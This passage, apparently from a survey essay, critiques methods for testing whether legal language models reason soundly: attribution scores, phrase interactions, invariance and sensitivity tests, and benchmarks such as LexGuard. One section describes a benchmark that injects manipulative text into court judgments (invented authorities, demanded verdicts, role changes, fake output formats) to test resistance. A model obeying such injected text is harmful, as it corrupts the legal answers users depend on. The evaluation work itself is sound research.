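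Most of the gain in accuracy must come from the legal training, because BERT and LegalBERT share a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), and the gap between them (0.061) is nearly as large as the gap between the worst and best models (0.067). Belew instead attributes most of the differences between the models to their tokenisers. Tokenisers do complicate the analysis, since BERT's splits "preponderance" into four pieces, each with its own score.

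Belew also cites a theoretical result that casts doubt on the method itself. Attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves if their scores add up to the output and combine linearly, as those of integrated gradients do.

### Training a model to ignore distracting words

If attribution shows that a model relies on the wrong words, we might train it not to. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, using models built on a BERT-type legal encoder. The models predicted from the court's statement of facts whether the court had found a human rights violation.

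The dataset contained a strong cue that had nothing to do with human rights. Of the 3,549 cases without a violation, 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning the court rejected them without examining the complaint, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. These texts nearly always open with a sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, which in other judgments appears in a separate section. The word "represented" therefore occurred in 68% of the cases without a violation and 17% of those with one. The paper's main text links the word to violations, but its table of statistics shows the reverse. Paragraph numbers were another cue, because they start lower in inadmissible cases.

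The models used both cues. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1 score fell from 81 to 51 out of 100, which is close to guessing. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the prediction. This flip is better evidence than an attribution score because it shows directly that the word can change the prediction.

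To find more cues, the researchers trained very simple classifiers that checked for at most three words before making a prediction. They recorded the words these classifiers used, deleted those words from the data and trained new classifiers, repeating the process several times. An expert on the court then sorted the words into legally relevant and distracting. For predicting any violation, the words she judged distracting included "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "mr".

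The researchers then used adversarial training. Extra networks, called discriminators, try to tell from the model's internal summary of a case whether it contains the distracting words, how long it is and which country is the defendant. The discriminators learn to do this as well as they can, while the main model learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{outcome}}-\sum_k\lambda_k L_k$$

where $L_{\text{outcome}}$ is its error in predicting the judgment, $L_k$ is the error of discriminator $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that discriminator matters. Because of the minus sign, the model benefits when the discriminators fail, so it learns to discard the information they need.

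To see whether this redirected the models, the researchers combined integrated-gradients scores into a score for each paragraph. They then took as many top-scoring paragraphs as an expert had marked as relevant and compared the two sets. The table gives the percentage that matched for four versions of the task.

| Model | Any violation | Articles the applicant invoked | Articles violated | Articles violated, given those invoked |
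|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 28.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Original model | 29.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.5 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial training on all cues | 34.5 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 44.9 |

Agreement rose on every task, and prediction accuracy hardly changed. But each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and even the best model's top paragraphs mostly weren't the ones the expert had marked. Either the model still relied on the wrong passages, or integrated gradients poorly identified the ones it relied on. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model partly switched to cues they hadn't identified.

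The expert's sorting of words is also debatable. The expert classed "religious" as distracting because by itself it does not state the content of any legal norm, whereas "freedom" does. Another lawyer might well disagree, and the study used only one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* has since tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, on cases from the same court, but it assesses the model's responses and does not trace predictions to input words.

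### Interactions between phrases

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) score combinations of phrases, not just single words, in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who restricted a model's attention.) An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), contains many of the details.

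The method first converts the model's answer into a score. If the model assigns probability $p$ to an answer token, that token's score is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the score of an answer with several tokens is the sum of its tokens' scores. For a one-token answer, scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 50%, 62%, 73% and 95%.

The researchers then choose ten phrases in a case and hide them in every possible combination, which gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 versions of the text. To hide a phrase, they overwrite its embeddings with a fixed vector. The text outside these ten phrases always stays visible.

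An AND interaction is an effect that occurs only when all the phrases in a set are visible. For a set $S$ it is

$$I^{\text{AND}}_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the score when only the phrases in $T$ are visible and $|S|$ is the number of phrases in $S$. For two phrases, this means taking the score with both, subtracting the scores with each alone and adding the score with neither. With the scores from the example above, the joint effect of "axe" and "injured" is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. The single effects are 1 and 0.5, and all three add up to 3. This is the part of the score that integrated gradients split between the two phrases.

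An OR interaction occurs when at least one phrase in the set is visible. Suppose "punched" and "struck" each raise a score from 0 to 1, but the score is still 1 when both are visible. We could describe these scores with three AND effects (+1 for each word and −1 for the pair), but a single OR effect of +1 is simpler.

Chen and colleagues then had people label each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, depending on how it bears on the judgment. In one case, condensed here, Andy and Bob deceived Charlie, and the three argued. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, injuring him slightly. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. The question is what crime Andy committed, and the accepted answer is assault. "With an axe" and "bit" are relevant because they are direct reasons for that answer. "Morning" and "had an argument" are irrelevant. "With a shovel" and "death" are forbidden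 because they describe what Bob did and its result.

An AND effect counts as reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. The method divides an OR effect equally among its phrases and counts only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. The reliability ratio is the total strength of the reliable effects, ignoring plus and minus signs, divided by the total strength of all effects above a small threshold.

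Suppose we add the forbidden phrase "shovel" to the example, and it raises the score by 1 in every version of the text.

| Effect | Size | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "axe" | 1 | reliable |
| "injured" | 0.5 | reliable |
| "axe" AND "injured" | 1.5 | reliable |
| "shovel" | 1 | unreliable |

The reliability ratio is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

### The audit of four models

Chen and colleagues audited two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B-Instruct and the Chinese BAI-Law-13B. The cases came from two English and three Chinese collections, with 100 cases chosen at random for each task. Two lawyers with over ten years' experience chose the ten phrases in each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then classified the phrases by majority vote. Their legal experience ranged from two to twelve years, and three had been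 criminal trial judges for over eight years.

The researchers report that over half of the interactions were unsound, even though they analysed only cases the models had judged correctly. Since the ratio weights interactions by strength, this presumably means over half of their total strength rather than over half of their number.

For the axe case, SaulLM's ratio was 41.5%. "Slightly injured" raised its score for assault by 0.47 and "bit" raised it by 0.33, as they should. But the mention of Bob's shovel raised it by 0.93, and "death" lowered it by 1.04, perhaps because a death suggests a more serious charge than assault. The researchers conclude that the model associates words such as the names of weapons with charges instead of working out who did what. A model that does this would also confuse passages A and C, in which different companies are responsible for the careless storage.

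The ratios vary a lot between cases. The next table gives three of them, with the number of relevant phrases among the ten.

| Case | Relevant phrases | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe attack with a second attacker | 4 | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Punch after an insult | 4 | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Robbery of a judge | 3 | 81.4% | 78.9% |

The number of relevant phrases gives a rough chance level for the ratio. If a model responded equally strongly to each of the ten phrases, and to no combinations, its ratios would be 40%, 40% and 30%. The two models' ratios are barely above this level on the axe case but far above it on the other two, where the models mostly responded to the relevant phrases. Only the axe case has forbidden phrases, which suggests that another person's violence misleads the models more than emotional language or a victim's job does. The paper's further examples fit this pattern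 less clearly. The ratio ranged from 32% to 68% in other cases with several people, and from about 33% to 87% in other cases with emotional phrases. The researchers also inserted irrelevant phrases into some of the case studies to see whether the models would use them.

The robbery case includes a simple test that doesn't depend on interactions. Two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home. When the text called Andy a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, SaulLM answered "robbery". When it called him a volunteer or a programmer, SaulLM answered "not mentioned". The victim's job doesn't affect whether this was robbery, so the change in the answer is a clear error.

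The reliability ratio did not reveal this error. It rose slightly, from 81.4% for the judge to 84.0% for the volunteer, as the answer became wrong. This is partly because an AND effect counts as reliable if it combines an irrelevant phrase with a relevant one. The combination of Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" therefore counted as reliable, even though it depends on his occupation.

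### Long reasoning and cancelling effects

Chen and colleagues also found that most of the strength came from interactions that each involved only a few phrases. They compare this to a model that only counts words, and think it challenges the belief that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning.

The experiment can't support the claim about reasoning because the prompt asked for the charge in one word and supplied the start of the answer. The models therefore had no chance to reason in writing, which DeepSeek-R1 was designed to do before it answers.

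Small interactions do not show that a model is only counting words, either. The names and the rest of the sentence stayed visible in all 1,024 versions, so "with an axe" may have a large effect on its own because the model has already connected the axe to Andy. Asking about Bob as well, using the same text, would help test this. If "with a shovel" affected the score for assault about equally whichever man the question named, the model would be ignoring who held the shovel.

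The audit also found that positive and negative effects often cancelled out. On a scale from 0 to 100%, nearly all the measurements of this cancellation were above 60%. The researchers treat it as a sign of noise and ambiguity. Some of it may be, but a model also needs opposing effects to apply the law correctly. In trade-secret law, for example, a disclosure and a nondisclosure agreement should affect the judgment in opposite directions.

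Cancellation also affects the reliability ratio. In the worked example, suppose that a second forbidden phrase, "death", lowers the score by 1 in every version. The full text's score returns to 3, as it was before we added Bob's actions, but the ratio falls to 3 out of 5, or 60%. Similarly, in SaulLM's axe case, three details of Bob's attack each changed the model's score for Andy, but their effects nearly cancelled out. The single effects of "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" were 0.93, 0.19 and −1.04, which add up to only 0.08.

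### Does exact reconstruction explain the model?

The method's main theoretical support is a theorem that the AND and OR effects reproduce the model's score on every masked version of the text. This is part of why Chen and colleagues treat the interactions as the inference patterns the model uses.

The theorem holds for any system. The two-phrase example has four scores, and we described them with four numbers: a starting value of 0 and effects of 1, 0.5 and 1.5. We could do the same for any other four scores, even random ones. With ten phrases, there are 1,024 scores and more than enough possible effects to match them. An exact match therefore shows that we did the arithmetic correctly, but it is not evidence of how the model computes its answer.

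The claim that a few interactions are enough is more informative, because it could turn out to be false. The earlier version of the paper reports that only about 0.5% of interactions were notably large. In SaulLM's analysis of the punch case, the 50 strongest effects averaged 0.078 and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. But the weak effects total about 10 (1,998 × 0.005), more than twice the strong effects' total of 3.9 (50 × 0.078). Many of the weak effects may cancel out, but a ratio that excludes the weakest could omit much of what the model does.

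The same scores can also have more than one exact description. The researchers choose the one with the smallest total strength, but two descriptions can tie. In the table with "axe", "injured" and "shovel", we can replace the single effects of "axe" and "shovel", each of size 1, with an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 1 between them. Every score stays the same, and so does the total strength of 4. However, half of the OR effect and all of the AND effect are now unreliable, so the reliability ratio falls from 75% to 62.5% (2.5 out of 4). It isn't clear how often this happens in real cases, but I would not put much weight on a difference as small as that between 41.5% and 44.5%.

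Masking also produces sentences unlike anything the model saw in training, such as one in which fixed vectors replace "with an axe" and "bit", so the scores may partly reflect the model's response to unfamiliar input. The researchers also trained these replacement vectors to make the interactions as sparse as possible, so some of the simplicity they found comes from their choice of mask. The mathematical proof that a few interactions suffice assumes that the network still works well on masked text and becomes more confident as more of the text is visible. These assumptions are plausible when only a few phrases are masked, but much less so when all ten key phrases are.

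### Which phrases should matter?

The ratio also depends on the annotators. The researchers chose simple cases, and agreement was high. In the axe case, all 16 annotators labeled "with a shovel" forbidden and "slightly injured" relevant. But three considered "hit" relevant to Andy's charge, and three thought the same of "had an argument".

These dissenters may be right. Many legal systems hold people who commit a crime together responsible for each other's acts. Andy and Bob had deceived Charlie together and attacked him in the same quarrel, so a prosecutor might well argue that Andy is responsible for Bob's blows. The quarrel could also be evidence of intent. A model that gives some weight to these phrases could be making a legal judgment that most annotators didn't share.

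A more basic difficulty is that a model applying a legal concept must also respond to words. If we hide "with no access controls" in passage A, a good lawyer's answer may change too, because the decisive fact is gone. A keyword detector would show the same large effect. "Axe", "bit" and "injured" are words we would put on a list for detecting violent crime, and a program using that list could score 100% for reliability.

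Attribution is therefore better at finding faults than at showing understanding. If Bob's shovel strongly affects the verdict on Andy, the model may be confusing the two men, and we can check this by rewriting the case.

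## Does a model's legal answer hold when only the wording or an irrelevant detail changes?

Rewriting a case is a more direct test than scoring its words. It needs no access to the model's activations, and the model reads ordinary text throughout. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the legal answer, such as the phrasing or a party's name, and checks whether the answer stays the same. The score is the share of items whose answer survives the change:

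$$\text{invariance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=f(x'_i)]$$

Here $x_i$ is an original text, $x'_i$ is its rewritten version, and $f$ gives the model's answer. The sum counts the pairs whose answers match. Passages A and B form one pair because Norvale's formula is unprotected in both, and C and D form another.

The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so invariance measures something different from accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after a rewording. If ten answers go from right to wrong, ten go from wrong to right, and the rest stay the same, its accuracy is unchanged, but its invariance is only 80%.

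### A paraphrase can change the law

This test works only if the rewording preserves the legal meaning, and ordinary paraphrases often don't. "The landlord shall repair the roof" imposes a duty, while "the landlord may repair the roof" only gives permission. A shopkeeper who sells spoiled meat because he never checks the fridge may be negligent, but he doesn't sell it knowingly. A paraphrasing program could replace "shall" with "may", or "negligently" with "knowingly", and still produce a fluent sentence. If the model then changed its answer, it would be right to do so, but the test would count the change as a failure. A lawyer therefore has to check whether a court could decide the two versions in each pair differently.

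Two texts can share most of their words and still lead to different legal answers, so measuring their similarity doesn't show whether a rewording preserves the answer. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) had a language model alter passages of EU law so that they pointed to a different answer. On average, 89% of the words found in either version appeared in both. One alteration changed the sum at which the European Commission had to inform the Council, raising it from 2,800 million to 2,900 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro). Another made an exemption depend on when a regulation was published instead of when it entered into force.

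### The HEUR score

Testing invariance shows whether a model's answers change, but not whether a particular cue misleads it. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) uses the HEUR ("heuristic") score to measure this for a cue chosen in advance. The score is the model's accuracy on items where the cue points to the right answer, minus its accuracy on items where the cue points to the wrong one.

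These studies test models from the BERT generation on tasks that are not legal. In one task, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another that contains all its words. "The banker saw the actor" follows from "The banker near the judge saw the actor", but "The lawyer visited the doctors" doesn't follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer". A model that relies on shared words classifies both as following.

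After one pass through the training data, the smaller BERT model got 97.3% of examples right when the shared words pointed to the correct answer and 3.6% when they pointed to the wrong one. Its HEUR score, the difference between these accuracies, was 93.7 points. After six passes, the accuracies were 62.0% and 43.5%, so the score fell to 18.5. Accuracy on an ordinary test set rose only from 83.8% to 84.5%, so that test did not show the change.

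The two kinds of item were equally common, so the model's overall accuracy on them rose only from about 50% to 53%. That is close to guessing, so the lower HEUR score doesn't mean that the model had learned the task. A larger model, RoBERTa-large, had almost the same HEUR score after one pass (99.8 − 81.4 = 18.4), but its overall accuracy was about 91%. A HEUR score is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

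The same problem arises with the four passages about Norvale. The next table adds a system that answers yes to everything.

| System | Answers kept (A to B, C to D) | HEUR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector | 0% | 100 | 50% |
| Always answers yes | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Applies the concept | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A system that ignores the passage scores the same on invariance and HEUR as one that applies the concept. Their accuracy differs only because the right answer is "no" for half of these passages. *Which Changes Matter?*, a 2026 benchmark, addresses this problem by also including changes that should alter the answer.

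### Insurance questions asked in nine ways

American courts often read a legal text as an ordinary speaker of English would. In 2024, federal judge Kevin Newsom described asking chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He argued that language models might help because they learn from so much everyday language.

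In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. Each scenario defines a type of cover and describes a loss. For example, a policy covers damage to a car's accessories, and a minor accident damages a GPS device inside the car. The model has to judge whether the policy covers the GPS device, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

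The researchers kept the scenario fixed and asked the question in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the loss was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes", or whether it was *not* covered. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the loss was covered, or that it was not. The last two versions offered the judgments as options A and B, in either order. The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, including several of Meta's Llama models. All predate 2025, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible first words of its answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

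Models gave the same judgment in all nine wordings of a scenario in only nine of 2,070 model-scenario pairs (15 models and 138 scenarios). Unanimity across nine wordings is a demanding standard. A milder measure is the share of wordings in which a model gave its majority judgment. The table shows both measures for three models, calculated from the paper's counts, along with the values coin tosses would produce.

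| Model | Scenarios with one judgment throughout | Average share giving the majority judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 of 138 | 82% |
| Llama 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0 of 138 | 71% |
| Llama 1B, trained to follow instructions | 0 of 138 | 56% |
| Coin tosses | about 0.5 of 138 | 64% |

GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than chance, but far from reliable. The smallest Llama model was less consistent than chance, probably because it kept answering "yes" or choosing the first option. In five of the nine wordings, that answer means that the policy covers the loss, and in the other four it means the opposite. A model that always answered this way would split five to four on every scenario, as this one did on 129 of the 138.

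When the question was worded as a plain yes-or-no, three models each gave the same judgment on all 138 scenarios, and three more each gave the same judgment on at least 127. If the test had kept that question and reworded only the scenarios, these models could have earned nearly perfect invariance scores without using the scenarios at all.

The models gave the minority judgment most often when asked whether they disagreed that the loss was covered, and least often when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Four wordings accounted for 67% of the minority judgments. Even without those four, the models were unanimous on only 33% of scenarios.

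This failure may have little to do with insurance. A model could understand the policy and still lose track of the negatives in a question like "Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" In one of the nine wordings, the more people thought a loss was covered, the less the larger Llama model did. The relation was weak, but a model that followed the scenario and overlooked a negation would produce this pattern. Unstable answers show that the wording influenced the output, but the model may still have represented the concept and made the error later, when turning its judgment into "yes" or "no".

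Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5's judgments were relatively stable across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but still diverged from people's.

An earlier study by Jonathan Choi varied the wording much more freely. He had a language model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the models' probabilities were very sensitive to phrasing. *Generative Gap Filling* objects that Choi's study reports the spread of the results but not how often the verdict flips. A shift in the probability of "covered" from 49% to 51% reverses the verdict, while a much larger shift from 55% to 95% leaves it unchanged. Some paraphrases also changed the wording substantially, so they need the kind of legal check described above.

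### How do people compare?

The insurance scenarios come from an earlier survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, with about 30 judgments per scenario. Purushothama and colleagues tested how well each model's probabilities predicted the share of respondents who thought the loss was covered. They report R², the proportion of the variation in respondents' judgments that a straight-line relation with the model's probabilities accounts for. With the wording that worked best for each model, GPT-4 reached 0.60, the larger Llama model reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27.

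The researchers then used the human data to choose the best cutoff for turning each model's probabilities into a judgment. With this cutoff, GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would match the majority on 61%. In one scenario that GPT-4 missed, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did. The question was specifically about the phrase "internal source", which a bathtub seems to fit, and the model may have given too little weight to the requirement that the liquid be water.

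Whether 83% is good enough depends on whether a model should be compared with perfect accuracy or with a court, and this is the main disagreement between two studies with similar numbers. Purushothama and colleagues think that being wrong one time in six defeats the purpose of the tool. Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* compares models with judges who used dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation in real cases, and finds that the models were about as good as the judges at predicting how people read a text. On his cases, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople 78% of the time, or 83% where a clear majority of laypeople agreed.

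*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models and people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less. This lower variation doesn't show that models are more stable than people when only wording or irrelevant details change, because people can disagree with each other while each of them answers consistently.

Purushothama and colleagues did not put the same question to people in all nine wordings, which a fair comparison would require. They acknowledge that the double negative is hard for people too. Their results therefore show that the models were unstable, but not that the models were less stable than people.

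### Facts about the parties and the procedure

A test can also change a legally irrelevant fact while keeping the wording almost the same. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They varied 65 features of the parties and the procedure, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast online. Replacing the sentences about these features produced 177,100 versions of the facts. Their legal experts excluded cases in which a feature could matter legally. For example, the researchers did not vary a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because holding public office can be part of the offence.

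The study covered 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized ones that did not reason before answering. Each model gave a prison sentence in months, and any difference between versions counted as a change. The main analysis used 15 models at their least random setting. On average, the prison sentence changed in 15% to 18% of cases (the paper gives both figures), so the average invariance score was 82% to 85%.

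Some of these changes may be noise. Models can give different answers to identical text, and Purushothama and colleagues report that Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found considerable instability of this kind in legal questions. An invariance test should therefore also run the unchanged text several times to measure how often the answer changes anyway.

Hu and colleagues dealt with noise by looking for a direction. Random changes should lengthen sentences about as often as they shorten them, whereas bias pushes one way. The researchers estimated

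$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1)=\gamma+\alpha\cdot\text{feature}+\beta_{\text{case}}+\varepsilon$$

where $\beta_{\text{case}}$ absorbs everything that the versions of one case have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The coefficient $\alpha$ then measures the effect of the feature. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 means that it makes a typical sentence about 10% longer.

With 96 such comparisons for each model, about five should look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more than that. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten of the 13 models with results for that feature, and the victim's age in only one. Where sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences. Where household registration mattered, defendants registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions.

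The models whose answers changed most often showed fewer significant biases, probably because random variation hides a systematic effect. Making the models' output more random also produced more changes and fewer detectable biases. A model with a high invariance score may therefore be more consistently unfair than one with a low score.

The level of the court was one of the features with the most bias. In China, as elsewhere, higher courts tend to hear more serious cases, so the name of the court helps to predict a long sentence without being a reason for one. A model trained on real judgments could easily pick up this cue. But using the cue doesn't show that the model lacks the legal concepts involved, just as a judge who is harsher on rural defendants may still know what theft is.

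### Misleading legal texts

Molfetta and colleagues changed the legal sources instead of the case. They had a language model write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered the questions with no legal text, with the true texts, and with texts altered to suggest a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

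| Model | No text | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

The researchers conclude that models defer too readily to anything that looks like legal authority, and that larger models do so more. Accuracy falls a lot, but it isn't clear that the models are making a mistake. In one question, a 1983 regulation changes the rules for catching saithe but leaves herring under an older regulation. The altered version adds that the new regulation applies to all fishing voyages completed after its publication. A careful reader of that version might well conclude that the new rules cover herring too, but the answer key still follows the real law.

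If the test is whether a model applies the law it is given, many of these changes should alter its answer. The low scores are consistent with models applying the changed texts. Two models scored around 14%, well below guessing, so the texts led them to particular wrong options rather than just confusing them. The same two models also made the best use of the true texts. However, the prompt warned that details might be incomplete or misleading, so a model that remembered the real law had some reason to doubt the text.

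The paper also argues that this weakness is worse in law than in medicine. This holds for the two GPT-OSS models, which scored over 50% on altered medical texts, and to a lesser extent for Gemini. But the other four models scored lower on medicine than on law.

### Altered answer formats

Changes to a question's format are easier to interpret because they leave the legal sources alone. Molfetta and colleagues tried six on an older set of multiple-choice law questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, four of these made little difference, moving average accuracy by at most 6.3 percentage points: using Roman numerals as labels, removing the labels, always putting the right answer last, and asking for the wrong options instead of the right one. More answers could have changed than these averages show, because switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. The models also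 ran with some randomness, which would change a few answers anyway.

A fifth change replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct" and left the law and the facts the same. A model that knew the answer could notice that it was missing. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 51.8% for Gemini and from 77.6% to 46.4% for GPT-OSS. On many questions, the models chose a wrong option even though they had identified the right answer when it was listed. They may have been choosing the most plausible option without checking whether it was true.

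The last change removed the question and left only the four options. In most cases this should have made the right answer impossible to work out, but Gemini still chose it 65.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 59.8%. Something in the options, perhaps their phrasing, must have indicated the right answer. These published questions may also have been in the models' training data. Testing with newly written rules would help to exclude that possibility.

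## Does the answer change when a legally decisive fact changes?

A model can keep its answer through every rewording because it follows the facts or because it ignores them. A sensitivity test separates these possibilities by changing a fact on which the legal outcome depends, so that the right answer changes too. (Other tests keep the facts and swap the legal authority, as *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) does.) A pair counts as a success only if the model is right both before and after the edit:

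$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x'_i)=y'_i]$$

Here $y_i$ and $y'_i$ are the correct answers for the two versions, and they differ. Checking only that the answer changed would be too lenient, because a model can be wrong about both versions and still give different answers.

In the Norvale passages, switching from A to C or from B to D changes whether the formula is unprotected. The table adds these two pairs to the invariance pairs used earlier (A to B and C to D).

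| System | Answers to A, B, C, D | Invariance | Answer changed (A to C, B to D) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | yes, yes, yes, yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reacts to every edit | yes, no, no, yes | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Keyword detector | yes, no, yes, no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Applies the concept | yes, yes, no, no | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers should preferably use the same cases to test whether a system changes its answer when a legally decisive fact changes and whether it keeps its answer when only legally irrelevant details change. They need both tests because a system that reacts to every edit would do well on the first, and one that always answers yes would do well on the second.

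### A benchmark with both kinds of change

*Which Changes Matter?* sorts edits to a criminal case by whether they should alter the legal answer.

| What the edit affects | Examples | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| People and procedure | the defendant's wealth, the level of the court | no |
| Wording | paraphrase, a different order of description | no |
| The governing rule | adding a similar statute that doesn't apply, or an invented authority | no |
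| Immaterial facts | adding irrelevant details | no |
| The conclusion | adding an irrelevant expert opinion or an order to convict | no |
| Elements of the offence | conduct, amount, severity of harm, causation | yes |
| Mental state | negligence instead of intent | yes |
| Conditions and exceptions | self-defence, attempt, surrender | yes |
| Boundaries between statutes | theft or fraud, robbery or extortion | yes |

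The type of edit doesn't always determine whether the answer should change. In one breakdown of the results, only half of the 18 edits to amounts changed which statutes applied, presumably because the others crossed no legal threshold. Chinese law generally punishes selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine with up to three years in prison, and selling between 10 and 50 grams with at least seven. Changing 2 grams to 9 should therefore leave the sentencing range the same, while changing 9 grams to 11 should raise it.

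To test changes that should matter, the researchers generated 8,000 pairs of short Chinese cases from templates for offences such as bribery, drug dealing and traffic accidents. Each pair lists the statutes that apply before and after the facts are edited. In one bribery case, the edits add an intermediary, the detail that the bribe was for a benefit, and a suspect's surrender. The recorded change is that Article 67, on voluntary surrender, now applies.

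The paper does not report that lawyers checked these labels. Because a pair can combine several edits, it is not possible to tell from a wrong answer alone which edit the model handled incorrectly. More than half of the edits classed as "noise" belong to pairs whose correct answer changed.

The experiment on changes that should not matter is narrower than the taxonomy. The researchers took real judgments, which are much longer than the template cases, and added text meant to manipulate the model. The additions cited invented authorities, demanded a particular verdict, gave the model a new role or imitated the expected output format. The scores from this experiment therefore measure resistance to manipulation and provide little evidence about how the model handles paraphrases or facts about the parties.

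The researchers compared four systems on both halves, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. LexGuard is their own method, which adds a logic solver.

| System | Match with the new statutes | Exactly right after the edit | Answer kept despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 74.3% | 69.1% | 5.7% |
| With instructions for legal reasoning | 75.0% | 70.8% | 4.0% |
| With worked examples | 73.6% | 73.6% | 7.4% |
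| LexGuard | 83.5% | 77.0% | 26.0% |

The match score gives partial credit, so in the bribery case a model that leaves out the surrender can still earn credit for naming the right bribery statute. The 74.3% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 accounted for three quarters of the changes. "Exactly right" is closer to a sensitivity score, although it doesn't require the model to have been right about the original case.

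LexGuard's score for finding the specific offence also varied with the type of edit. It was 51% for edits to a suspect's mental state or role and 78% for edits to expression. This suggests that the edits that matter most in law may be the hardest, but only 24 edits changed mental state or role.

The last column is less alarming than it looks because the task makes it hard to keep an answer unchanged. The real cases involve about five statutes each, and adding or dropping one counts as a change. Even without manipulation, LexGuard named exactly the right statutes in only 5% to 11% of cases. Some answers might have changed even if the researchers had run the same text twice. The results also don't show that GPT-5.2 is sensitive but not invariant, because the two halves use different cases and different scores.

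### What the logic solver adds

LexGuard first has a language model translate statutes into formal conditions. One copy of the model then reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each extracts facts and proposes statutes. Finally, a program called Z3 checks whether the extracted facts satisfy each statute's conditions and discards the statutes whose conditions aren't met.

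For a man who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine, the solver checks the sentencing rules from most to least severe. It rejects the rules for large and medium quantities, then the rule for small quantities with serious circumstances, and arrives at a maximum of three years. If the extracted quantity were 20 grams, the solver would stop at the rule requiring at least seven years. The defendant's wealth can't affect this step because none of the rules include it as a condition.

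However, the solver depends on the facts the language model gives it. In the same example, according to the judgment, police arrested the man and he confessed, but the model recorded a voluntary surrender. The judgment also lists earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, which the model turned into criminal convictions. The solver could not check these facts against the judgment, so it confirmed that the rules on surrender and repeat offenders both applied.

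The solver improves accuracy. On one set of real cases, removing it lowered the F1 score for identifying specific offences from 79 to 61 out of 100, below the 70 that GPT-5.2 achieved alone. But LexGuard's better scores are weak evidence that the language model represents legal concepts, because the solver applies the rules. The model still has to recognise which facts satisfy a condition, and it can make mistakes there by relying on wording.

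### Theft and fraud in almost the same words

Theft and fraud are among the benchmark's examples of statutes that are easy to confuse. Here are two invented cases:

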